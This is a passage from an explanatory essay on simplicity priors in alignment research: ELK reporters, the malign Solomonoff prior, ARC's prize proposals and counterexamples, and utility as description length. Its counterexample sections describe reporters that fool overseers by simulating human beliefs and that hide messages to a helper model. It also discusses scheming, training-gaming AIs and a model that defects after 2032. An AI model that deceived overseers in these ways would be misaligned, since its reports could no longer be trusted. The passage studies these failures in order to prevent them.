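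In Christiano's imagined case, the direct translator is longer because it has to specify a language. It needs rules that connect the AI's internal variables to words like "diamond", "stolen" and "room", and the meanings of words contain a lot of information that no code can compress. The human simulator doesn't need these rules, because a world model that predicts people well already represents people who understand the language. The simulator only has to point to the part of the model that predicts their answers.

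But if the world model already contains the language, the direct translator might be able to reuse it too. Evan Hubinger considers this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He imagines a model that derives statements about the world by logical deduction. One version translates the relevant statement into English. The other looks for a derived statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. The relevant comparison is how many extra bits each version needs once the world model is in place.

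Hubinger thinks the direct translator could very plausibly make up for all its extra bits by reusing parts of the world model. In Christiano's example, it would need to reuse 9,000 of its 10,000 bits to match the alternative's length. The two would then be equally short, so the designers would still need something else to favour the direct translator.

He also gives two cases where borrowing fails. In one, the world model represents people as collections of neurons. It predicts their answers correctly but contains no dictionary that the translator could easily read. In the other, the world model represents how people turn facts into words, including their mistakes and biases. The shortest way to borrow that procedure is to copy it whole, because removing the errors would take extra bits. A translator that copies the errors behaves like the human simulator.

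The 9,000-bit gap is therefore an assumption about how the world model stores its knowledge of people, and nobody has measured it. Christiano also proposed a scheme with two answer heads, meant to make the translator's extra bits save at least as many bits elsewhere.

### When the reporter has to model people from scratch

Christiano and colleagues also consider a reporter that can't reuse anything the predictor has learned about people. This seems at first to strongly favor the direct translator, which needs only a formula for each human concept, while the human simulator has to include the whole human Bayes net, a method for reasoning with it, and a way of extracting the footage from the predictor. The direct translator might be even shorter by comparison if the designers trained a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, because the human simulator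 would still need most of the human's model.

The builder therefore proposes a penalty on the reporter's complexity. The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. As the predictor grows, the formulas in the direct translator can keep getting longer, while the length of the human simulator depends on the human's model, which stays the same size.

Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator has to identify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to identify which arrangements of molecules make up a body. Representing the room as atoms, and then as fields, adds further layers of translation. At some point the translator may become longer than a complete model of the human.

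Christiano and colleagues don't consider this a realistic example, and they note that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the layers can't continue forever. They are more worried about messy differences, where the AI's internal variables aren't simply more detailed versions of human ones. They think translation could already be complicated for existing neural networks.

They prefer this counterexample to the one where the reporter reuses the predictor's knowledge of people, because this one needs fewer assumptions. Even if a designer stopped the reporter from reusing that knowledge, the reporter could still build its own model of people. If that model were shorter than the translation, the complexity penalty would still favour it.

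### The Game of Life example

Christiano and colleagues make the comparison more exact by moving it to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The predictor knows these rules. It keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and uses the rest to predict future observations. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. For example, an object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and an "active" region emits a type D object on 2% of steps. An object of type A has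 size 4 and stays still.

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that forms a D, then adds the probabilities of all the histories that contain that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator takes each history, works out the counts a person would see, and applies the person's rules about objects to those counts. If another arrangement of cells produces the counts that people associate with a D, the human simulator will report a D that isn't there.

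The two programs are short except for the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's rules for how objects behave, which can become long. As the objects get larger, the list grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules grow more slowly.

Suppose describing an object's behaviour takes 100 bits plus the bits needed to state its size, and listing its pattern takes one bit per cell. For an object in a box of 64 cells, the pattern takes 64 bits and the behaviour takes 106, so the direct translator is shorter. For an object in a box of 10,000 cells, the pattern takes 10,000 bits and the behaviour takes about 113, so the direct translator is longer. A complexity penalty would therefore select the right reporter for small objects and the wrong one for large objects, even though people ask the same questions about both.

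The result depends on the patterns having no description shorter than a list of cells. A large pattern made of repeated parts would take fewer bits to describe. A program could also search for a pattern that behaves the way people say a D behaves. This would bring the two lengths much closer together but require an enormous amount of computation. Still, the example shows that the intended translation can be longer even when the concept is perfectly clear and the AI's model of the world is exactly right.

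### A prior over every program

In the vault example, the breaker chose which reporters to compare. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a simplicity prior over all programs. Under this prior, the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, for instance, we compare the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

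Christiano argued in 2016 that beings inside some of the programs might deliberately manipulate these predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length. It starts with an invented programming language, python^10, in which a programmer has to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, while putting an ordinary Python program in quotation marks and executing it takes 66. The saving is much greater for longer programs, so the shortest python^10 program for nearly any task would run ordinary Python. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, those programs would bypass them.

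Suppose we want to predict what a certain person will type. One program simulates the person and her surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out her typing. The second program takes vastly more computation but may be shorter, because the early universe could be much simpler to describe than a person. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what she will type and are writing it down.

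The argument that programs of the third kind could control our predictions needs four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings arise.
2. The beings can discover that their universe has a short program, and infer that people elsewhere may be using its output as a prediction.
3. They care enough about decisions in other universes to try to influence them.
4. They can control some part of their universe that a short program reads out, and through it predict our data about as cheaply as the best honest program does.

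If all four hold, the inhabitants can keep their program's weight high by predicting correctly for a long time. Then, when someone relies on the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants can output whatever prediction leads to the decision they want.

For the first premise, Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to describe a Game of Life universe. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. A starting pattern in an 8-by-8 box takes 8 bytes, and specifying which cell to read and how often takes about 2. The total is around 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The starting pattern is the weak point of the estimate, because Xu is only guessing that 64 cells are enough to produce intelligent life.

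The fourth premise is the hardest to believe, because an honest program doesn't need to go through another universe. Xu answers that the inhabitants can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. The length of their universe's program depends on which universal machine the prior uses. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that favours them, and they can ignore the others. If one decision in a thousand is important, they can ignore the other decisions too. Together these factors give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. An honest program doesn't get this advantage, because it has to specify which camera to read and when. It is unknown whether 30 or 40 bits would make up for the extra length of going through another universe.

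### Replies to the argument

One natural objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that keeps predicting well. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to turn malign, because its inhabitants' decision to do so follows from the universe the program already describes.

Another objection is that different civilisations want different things, so their efforts should cancel out. Xu thinks the simplest such universe might dominate, since weight falls exponentially with description length. Even if 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could try to exert influence with a 1% chance and otherwise leave it to the others.

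Michael Cohen raises a more technical problem in the discussion of his *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The inhabitants can study the physics of their universe, but they can't learn from it which events the program outputs. He imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce however intelligent they are. They could guess at random, but their guesses would be right no more often than the prior already implies. Cohen concludes that their reasoning saves no bits compared with writing the output rule into the program directly.

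Christiano replies in the same discussion that the inhabitants don't need to identify a single rule. They can ignore the many rules they can't influence and send the same message through many channels at once, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter or in unusually energetic collisions. The honest program also has to locate its output. To read the data from a camera on Earth, it has to find a particular pattern of magnetisation on a hard drive that is moving through space. Christiano thinks a signal designed to be easy to read would take far fewer bits to pick out.

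The disagreement is therefore about how the prior's weight is divided between programs that read an ordinary camera and programs that read a deliberate signal. Christiano is confident of the answer, but neither he nor Cohen has calculated it for a realistic universe.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands. They ask which choice their president will approve of in ten years. By any normal calculation the answer is war. But the oracle also considers that it may be in a simulation, in which case whoever runs the simulation controls what it will observe and could use that control to change its answer.

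In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly concern its own observations. Such an AI must explain why it sees the world from one particular viewpoint. "Someone is simulating this viewpoint" may take fewer bits than the laws of physics plus directions for finding the viewpoint. One commenter suggested that the AI could hold back whenever its motivations conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would never act, while one that allowed some margin would still follow the simulation hypothesis, because it would find it astronomically more likely. The commenter called these good points but found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this kind.

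In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he used to, though he still has many reservations. He points out that Solomonoff's method doesn't treat the predictor as running on a computer inside the world it predicts. This is a mistake in the prior, because anything that predicts our universe is also part of it, and Wyeth thinks outside beings might be able to exploit the mistake.

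### What limits on computation change

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior or Kolmogorov complexity exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned the argument on these grounds in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). One reply was that people would use an approximation, which we can assume for the sake of theory is a good one. If every workable approximation favoured fast programs, the argument would have to be redone to account for this.

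A simple approximation considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after T steps. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that this version keeps much of the original's appeal. Its total error exceeds that of any predictor within the limits by at most about that predictor's length in bits.

The limit on running time excludes any program that needs more than T steps to simulate a universe, wait for intelligent life and let it study physics. But T must be large enough for the honest program to run, so whether the limit excludes a malign program depends on how much slower the simulated civilisation is. The error bound caps the total error but doesn't restrict when the errors occur. If the honest program is a million bits long, the approximation may lose up to a million bits to mistakes, and a malign program could concentrate its mistakes in the most important decisions.

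Xu also discusses the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that takes 10^30 steps is penalized by only about 100 bits, but that is more than the advantage of 30 to 40 bits that Xu guesses the inhabitants have. He thinks a speed prior might therefore let honest programs win, though a universe with very fast inhabitants could still beat them. He also cites Hubinger's argument that a fast program can contain slow parts. For example, the fastest way to classify images might be to search briefly for a neural network and then run it, and requiring the search to find a fast network could take more time than it saves.

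Limits on computation remove the simplest version of the malign prior, in which hypotheses aren't penalized for running time, but they don't remove Matolcsi's version. His oracle only has to assign high probability to the hypothesis that it is being simulated, and it can do that without simulating another universe in detail.

### What "simple" means for a trained network

Christiano extended his worry about priors to neural networks in *Better priors as a safety problem*. He thinks that fitting a network implicitly uses the wrong prior, so the network generalises in ways people wouldn't endorse. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly draw on Solomonoff's method to help explain modern deep learning. The vault and malign-prior arguments would both matter more in practice if training favoured the model with the shortest description.

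In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith complains that people often leave "simplicity" undefined in arguments like these. He separates three meanings. The first, which Hubinger uses, is the length of a program, written in a language like Python, that does the same thing as the network. This length depends on the language, and Carlsmith doesn't want to assume that all the measures reflect some deeper, objective simplicity. The second is the number of parameters the network uses to carry out its algorithm. In the third, people call a hypothesis simple merely because it had a high prior probability, so saying that simpler hypotheses are more probable tells us nothing.

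It is also unclear whether gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, selects for any of these. Carlsmith is fairly convinced by one argument that it does, which is that an algorithm using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work and so should improve the network's score. He also cites experiments suggesting that randomly initialised networks are more likely to compute simple functions, though he hasn't looked into them in depth.

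Carlsmith doubts that training favours simplicity so strongly that the path it takes doesn't matter. Suppose a network with a detailed world model could represent "maximise hydrogen" more simply than any other long-term goal. A strong enough preference for simplicity would then give it that goal even if it had been trained entirely on collecting gold coins. He expects a network's goals to have more to do with what it encountered in training.

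The possible savings also look small. He supposes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, so each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But a capable network needs those concepts anyway to predict the world, so the only additional parameters are those needed to put an existing concept to a new use. If the network had 2^50 concepts, an efficient scheme could identify any of them with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the network.

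Carlsmith is comparing possible goals, but the same reasoning applies to the vault. If the direct translator could point to concepts that the predictor already has, it might need far fewer than 10,000 bits. Even if Christiano's gap of 9,000 bits were real, at one parameter per bit it would be less than a hundred-millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network. A simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favor the human simulator because of that gap, but the gap might have no effect on gradient descent. The reporter that gradient descent finds could depend instead on which method of answering the network happens to learn first.

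## Proposed repairs to the objective and how each can be satisfied wrongly

If a plain preference for short reporters can favour the human simulator, the designers can change what counts towards the length. Christiano, his colleagues at ARC and outsiders proposed ways to do this, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Each proposal gives the direct translator credit for something the human simulator seems to lack. For most proposals, someone then found a bad model that earns the same credit. Some of these counterexamples need much stronger assumptions than others.

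### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano started from an illustration in which the direct translator takes N + 10,000 bits in total and the human simulator takes N + 1,000, where N is the length of the world model. The translator and the world model both have to describe human language. He wanted the translator's bits to offset the bits for that part of the world model, so that the same information would count only once.

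His scheme gives one model two heads (final components that produce answers), the direct translator and the human simulator. Training has two stages. The first sets both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second sets the rest, and is limited to versions of the model in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

A condition like this saves bits because it shortens the list of candidates. If one candidate in 1,024 meets the condition, Alice and Bob can ignore the others, and she needs 10 fewer bits to name the one she means. Christiano supposes that only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people uses language correctly on a varied training set. Requiring the heads to agree then saves 10,000 bits. The two stages together take

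(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits,

which is exactly the length of the human simulator on its own.

A simplicity prior alone could in principle achieve this saving, because a short program could state the first stage and then search for a second stage that makes the heads agree. But the program would have to repeat that enormous search every time it answered a question. Christiano's scheme does the search during training instead.

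The saving depends on how rare correct language is among the candidates. If one in 2^4,000 possible people spoke correctly, agreement would save only 4,000 bits and the total would be N + 7,000. Christiano accepts that this could happen. His extreme example is a model that simulates physics from the big bang until language evolves, since the people in it would probably speak sensibly. He thinks a separate training method could deal with such cases.

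### Breaking the tie

Even if the sum is right, it only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano would collect ordinary labels from a person at the scene and careful labels from a slower process that uses cameras, many people and AI assistants. The agreement condition uses only questions that the ordinary process gets right. The head that produces the final answers must also fit some questions that the ordinary process gets wrong, so it can't be a simulator of ordinary labels.

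For illustration, he supposes that simulating the careful process takes 2,000 bits. The main possibilities are then as follows.

| Head that gives the final answers | Other head | Bits for both heads | Saved by agreement | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Simulator of ordinary labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Simulator of careful labels | Direct translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
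| Simulator of careful labels | The same simulator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Simulator of careful labels | Simulator of ordinary labels | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |

The objective favors the direct translator, but Christiano calls the assumptions behind this result somewhat heroic. He worries most about whether the careful process takes more bits to simulate than the ordinary one. He hopes it does, because the careful process can include AI assistants as large as the model itself, which the model can't simply copy. But an efficient simulator of ordinary labels might need equally complicated tricks.

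He also worried about how training would make the heads agree. Gradient descent can adjust the world model as well as the heads, and two heads agree easily about a world where every question has a simple answer. If nothing ever happened in the modelled vault, both heads could answer "safe" every time. (An agent might benefit similarly from simplifying the real vault, but here only the model of it changes.) Christiano suggested holding the direct translator's answers fixed whenever training adjusts the model towards agreement, so that simplifying those answers would bring no reward. He thought this made the method much more likely to work, but also harder to analyse.

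### Hubinger's attacks on the agreement condition

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger points out that a model can define its heads so that comparing them tests something other than what the designers intend, which is whether the translator and the human simulator agree. Stating this other test adds only a few bits to the model's description, and the test then shortens the rest of the description by however many bits it makes unnecessary.

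One possible test is logical consistency. A human simulator could leave its entire world model to the second stage and require only that the model contain no contradictions. It would then save every bit that consistency determines. The designers' preferred model could include the same test, but the savings may overlap with those from agreement between the heads. Suppose consistency determines 3,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement between the heads then saves only the other 7,000, so the translator adds more bits than it saves.

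A more damaging test is whether the world model can predict one part of each training example from another, such as the end of a video from its beginning. A world model that can do this must contain most of what there is to know about the videos, probably including how the people in them talk. Agreement between the heads would then save almost no description length. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most serious problem for the original scheme.

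He therefore considers requiring agreement on every possible input, not just the training data. To use the prediction test, a model would first have to specify which inputs are real, and that might take as many bits as the world model itself. There may be shortcuts, though. If the data include cryptographically signed documents, a short program can recognise genuine documents without understanding them. Hubinger's remedy is to keep the training data away from the system that searches for disagreements, so that the system cannot produce signed documents. He doubts this is practical.

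Requiring agreement on every input also makes it easier to exploit awkward events that are missing from the training data. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. Describing what she would say might take far more bits than changing the model of people so that nobody ever chooses to live that long, which lets the model leave out everything about million-year-olds. No training example would reveal the change. Holding the translator's answers fixed helps, and Hubinger works out a version that gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage. He warns that this may not be enough if avoiding an event saves many bits.

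The last attack concerns people who understand nothing. The direct translator should disagree with people on questions beyond human understanding, so the designers can require agreement only on questions that the modelled person should be able to answer. A person who understands nothing meets that condition automatically, and she may be very easy to describe. If describing her takes 50 bits, she alone has a 2^(−50) share of the prior probability, so the condition can save at most 50 bits instead of 10,000. The two-headed model then takes at least N + 10,950 bits. The scheme fails even if training doesn't select her, because she only has to be one of the candidates that pass.

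Hubinger considers this basically fatal to the version that checks every input. The argument assumes that the designers use the model of the person to decide which questions she should understand. They could instead define a class of basic questions about the world without mentioning people, which Hubinger doesn't expect to be especially difficult. The attacks that use consistency and prediction assume instead that those tests provide some of the same information about language as agreement does. He also notes that the original sum leaves out the complexity of choosing what to leave for the second stage. He had no satisfactory answer to that, but thinks the problem might disappear for networks that could grow to any size with each parameter adding a constant amount to the total.

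### Rewarding a reporter for compressing the predictor

Christiano and colleagues suggest a more direct way to give the translator credit for its length. A translator works like a dictionary for one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. The answer would be nonsense with a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. The designers could therefore penalise each reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

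This logarithm is a number of bits. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a certain reporter gives consistent answers with only eight predictors. Given the reporter, identifying the right predictor takes only 3 more bits, so the reporter saves 997 bits. The bits a long translator saves can offset its length in this way, because its parameters also describe most of the predictor.

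However, a bad reporter can get the largest possible saving by memorising the predictor. Before answering a question, it compares a random part of the predictor with its own copy. If they match, it simulates a human; otherwise, it outputs nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, and the spot checks take very little computation. But the copy makes the reporter longer, so the result depends on the predictor's size. Suppose again that the translator takes 10,000 bits and the human simulator takes 1,000, and that the translator narrows the predictor down to eight possibilities.

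| What the designers have to write down | 1,000-bit predictor | 20,000-bit predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, plus 3 bits to identify the predictor | 10,003 | 10,003 |
| Human simulator with a copy of the predictor | 2,000 | 21,000 |

The rule picks the direct translator for the large predictor and the human simulator for the small one. The counterexample therefore requires a predictor that is much easier to describe than its translation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a low-level model of physics, which may track a huge number of atoms but takes only a short set of laws to describe.

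A realistic physical model would also have to specify which arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people, so it would have to contain everything the predictor knows about human psychology, which would take many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the method, because the human simulator would compress the predictor's knowledge of people just as well as the translator would. They consider the question open and see significant promise in the method when the predictor is much longer than the reporter, which they think is the typical case.

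The designers would also need a good test of whether a reporter and a predictor are consistent. To measure the saving, they would search for the simplest predictor that works with each reporter. With a weak test, the search would return a predictor that assigns certainty to nothing interesting ever happening. A stronger test would check how likely the predictor makes various events given others, and this predictor would fail because it gives almost every event far too low a probability.

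### Compressing the predictor's state

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new repairs. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and 32 prizes. To win, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed, but it could still win if ARC thought of a new one.

One winning idea, from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer among others, limits the reporter's input. A separate model compresses the predictor's state into a short code for the reporter, sufficient to answer a large set of questions. The designers reward the code for being short, or penalise it if another AI can use it to reconstruct the footage. If the code keeps the facts but discards the footage, answering truthfully should be easier than simulating a person.

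ARC's counterexample moves the human simulation into the compressor. The compressor receives the predictor's full state, so it can compute what a person would believe after watching the footage. It then encodes those beliefs as briefly as possible. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, which have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If people think only four combinations can occur, and that these are equally likely, the compressor needs 2 bits. Suppose a thief then takes the diamond without opening the door, which people consider impossible. The code has no entry for what happened, so the compressor records the combination that a person would infer from the footage. Any reporter that reads the code will repeat that person's mistake.

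A code built from human beliefs can also be much shorter than one that allows direct translation, because it discards everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to people. The counterexample therefore satisfies the objective better than the intended solution, at least if we count only bits.

But ARC isn't sure that anyone could compute this code. The simplest method would list every possible world to find how probable people would consider each set of answers, which would take far too long. Some settings allow efficient approximations of the best code, but it takes extra pessimism to assume that they exist in general. ARC thinks the proposal makes things harder for a bad reporter. In practice, it expects the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human simulation in others.

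### Rewarding answers that help another model

Another group of entries rewards the reporter for giving informative answers. The direct translator's answers reveal thefts that don't show in the footage, so they contain information about the predictor's state that the human simulator's answers lack.

Rewarding varied answers wouldn't be enough. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after watching the footage. Its answers would then vary without being true. The winning entries therefore add a second model, the helper, which uses the answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and they reward the reporter when the helper does well. A helper with limited computing power shouldn't be able to extract much from answers chosen in a random-looking way.

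But the reporter could send the helper a hidden message. "The diamond is safe" and "The diamond is still safe" mean much the same thing, so the choice between them can convey one bit about something else. The reporter could also use a shared code to answer questions that people can't check. Coded answers can carry more information than true ones. If the true answer to a question is "no" 95% of the time, it conveys about 0.29 bits on average, while an arbitrary answer can convey one bit. ARC thinks such channels are nearly always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to entries that failed in this way.

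Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a version in which the predictor itself gets information about the rest of the video's future only from the reporter's answers, so a reporter that leaves out a hidden theft will make the forecast worse. They propose blocking simple codes by penalising long or unpredictable answers, and by training another network to catch questions and answers that don't look human. They acknowledge that limiting answer length could make the predictor less accurate. In a reply to a comment, one of them also agrees that penalising unpredictable answers doesn't solve the general problem of hidden messages.

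In the harder case, the reporter hides a message in its choice of an entire imaginary world. It picks a world that fits the footage and human expectations, then answers every question as if that world were real. Its answers can carry information through facts that no camera shows, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The designers could exclude questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but tampering also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering has occurred. A reporter might use its answer to that question to send part of the message.

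This works only if the reporter can quickly find a suitable world and the helper can recover the message from the answers. ARC regards this as a substantial extra assumption and can describe only some cases where it would hold. Consistency checks across many questions could greatly increase the computation needed to produce such messages.

### Rewarding small changes to the reporter

Other winning entries measure the length of each change to the reporter rather than its total length. The designers train a series of increasingly complex predictors, with a new reporter for each, and penalise the bits needed to turn each reporter into the next. For a simple predictor, the direct translator may be shorter than the human simulator. If adapting it to each new predictor then takes 200 bits, while switching to a human simulator takes 1,000, the penalty should keep the translator in place throughout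 the series, even though its total length could eventually far exceed the human simulator's.

ARC objects that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might switch from tracking objects to tracking cells. The predictor could make this change gradually, giving the cell-based forecasts very little weight at first, but the translator would need a complete new dictionary as soon as they counted at all. If the dictionary takes 10,000 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000, the penalty favours adding the simulator. The resulting reporter would translate directly from the old model and simulate a human for the new one.

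This counterexample assumes there are no useful steps between the two ways of modelling the world. A predictor might develop its own translation between objects and cells, and the reporter could gradually learn from it. ARC replies that if the translation is longer than either model, the predictor may improve more by using the same bits for the new model.

### Using consistency to compress the reporter

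Rewarding a reporter for compressing the predictor fails when the predictor is already too simple to compress much. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it should then be possible to compress the translator instead. The designers would write only part of the translator and let a search fill in the rest, keeping whatever makes the answers consistent with what people already know.

For example, suppose a predictor describes everything in terms of quarks. Specifying which arrangements of quarks are diamonds could take a very long time. But the designers could instead search for an arrangement that is rare, hard and sparkly, and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A few such facts might be enough to single out diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds would serve as a check. The human simulator has to include all of those facts, so the translator could be shorter.

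A search like this could also replace the translator's long list of cells in the Game of Life example. It would only have to run once, before the reporter answered any questions. Combined with the reward for compressing the predictor, the search might make the predictor and translator together shorter than the predictor and human simulator.

The search must not return the human simulator, though. "Whatever would convince a person that a diamond is present" also fits most of what people believe about diamonds. To rule out the simulator, the designers need a short description of a family of functions that includes the translator but not the simulator. They could train a model to find this description, but Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such a description exists. They left the proposal open, with neither a decisive counterexample nor a reason to think it would work.

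In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about a related idea, looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. If the predictor has one variable for each of those facts and a strong connection between them, that connection is enough to explain why the direct translator's answers agree. The human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Explaining why that search succeeds takes longer, because the explanation must cover both the patterns in the footage and how they lead to the story. The designers could therefore ask for a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and prefer short explanations. Christiano and colleagues could not yet define an explanation precisely enough to turn this into a training rule.

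### ARC's later work on explanations

The Alignment Research Center later developed a way to measure explanations in bits, described in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It aims to use a mathematical explanation of how a network works to verify that the network won't behave dangerously in untested situations. Surprise accounting adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain in the network's behaviour once we accept it, and a good explanation makes this total small.

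The sum in surprise accounting looks like a two-part code, but the explanation has to be about a particular network. Suppose a circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin flip, the results contain 256 bits of surprise. Under MDL, we could reduce this to almost nothing by replacing the circuit with one that ignores its input and always outputs "true", but that wouldn't explain why the original circuit never outputs "false". Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed, so an explanation can save bits only by showing how the circuit's parts produce that result. This rules out one way of satisfying the objective wrongly, which is to describe a simpler system than the one in question.

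ARC allows these explanations to be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them. An explanation could therefore save many bits without helping the designers identify which of the vault predictor's variables stands for the diamond.

Accuracy has a larger role in ARC's more recent work. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) considers failures too rare to show up in random tests, such as a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tried several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. ARC now conjectures that, with enough information about a network's structure, a method that uses it can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling, for any given amount of computation. ARC has also started a public contest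 to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. In these tests, a short explanation gets no credit if its estimates are poor. But random networks have no diamonds to report on, so success there wouldn't show that the same methods can separate a direct translator from a human simulator.

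## Agents rewarded for a world that is easy to describe

An agent rewarded for a short record of the vault can earn the reward by making less happen there, much as it could shorten a record of coin flips by replacing a bent coin with a two-headed one. Whether this is a problem depends largely on who sets the code. If the designers fix it in advance, they choose which outcomes get short descriptions. But if the agent keeps refitting the code to what it observes, any predictable outcome gets a short description, including a bad one.

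### Every utility function is a code

The fixed-code case covers every agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes, as johnswentworth (2021) showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. (The username belongs to John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the paper on natural latents.) A utility function u(x) gives each outcome x a number for how good it is. To turn it into a code, we raise 2 to the power of each utility and divide by the total, so that the results sum to 1:

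Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes.

Q has the form of a probability distribution, but it isn't a forecast. It gives high probability to good outcomes, whether or not they are likely. The best code for Q spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Averaging over the outcomes that a plan might lead to gives

expected bits = log₂ Z − expected utility.

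Z is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number before taking the exponential changes the code but not the ranking of plans. The conversion also works in reverse, since we can treat minus the code length as a utility.

Suppose the diamond can end up in the vault (utility 2), at a bank (utility 1) or with a thief (utility 0). Then Z is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the three outcomes take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits.

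| Plan | Chance of vault, bank, thief | Expected utility | Bits in the fixed code | Bits in a code refitted to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.7 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Move the diamond if in doubt | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Give the thief the key | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 2.81 | 0 |

With the fixed code, guarding the vault gives the shortest description and helping the thief gives the longest. The last column assumes the agent can switch to the best code for each plan's odds. Helping the thief then gives the shortest description, because a theft that is certain to happen takes no bits to report.

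Wentworth splits the fixed-code length into the entropy of the outcomes, shown in the table's last column, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the plan's odds are from Q. For the theft, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 2.81 bits. He interprets the divergence as pressure on the agent to make the world look like one particular model. For example, a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the site in a code based on a model where a house is likely.

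The same steps work for every utility function. If we swap the utilities of "vault" and "thief", the theft gets the shortest code. Any good values therefore come entirely from Q, which the designers had to supply, and not from brevity.

### Paperclips without limit

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that no description can be shorter than zero bits, while some utilities have no upper limit. For example, someone who values paperclips may always prefer one more.

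Wentworth answers by taking a limit. Suppose each paperclip adds one unit of utility and there can be at most n − 1 of them. Z is then 2^n − 1, so describing x paperclips takes almost exactly n − x bits. Raising n lengthens every description by the same amount, so eight paperclips always take three bits fewer than five. If the number of paperclips is unbounded, every description becomes infinitely long, and Alice can no longer use the code to send Bob anything. But the differences stay finite, and an agent needs only the differences to compare outcomes.

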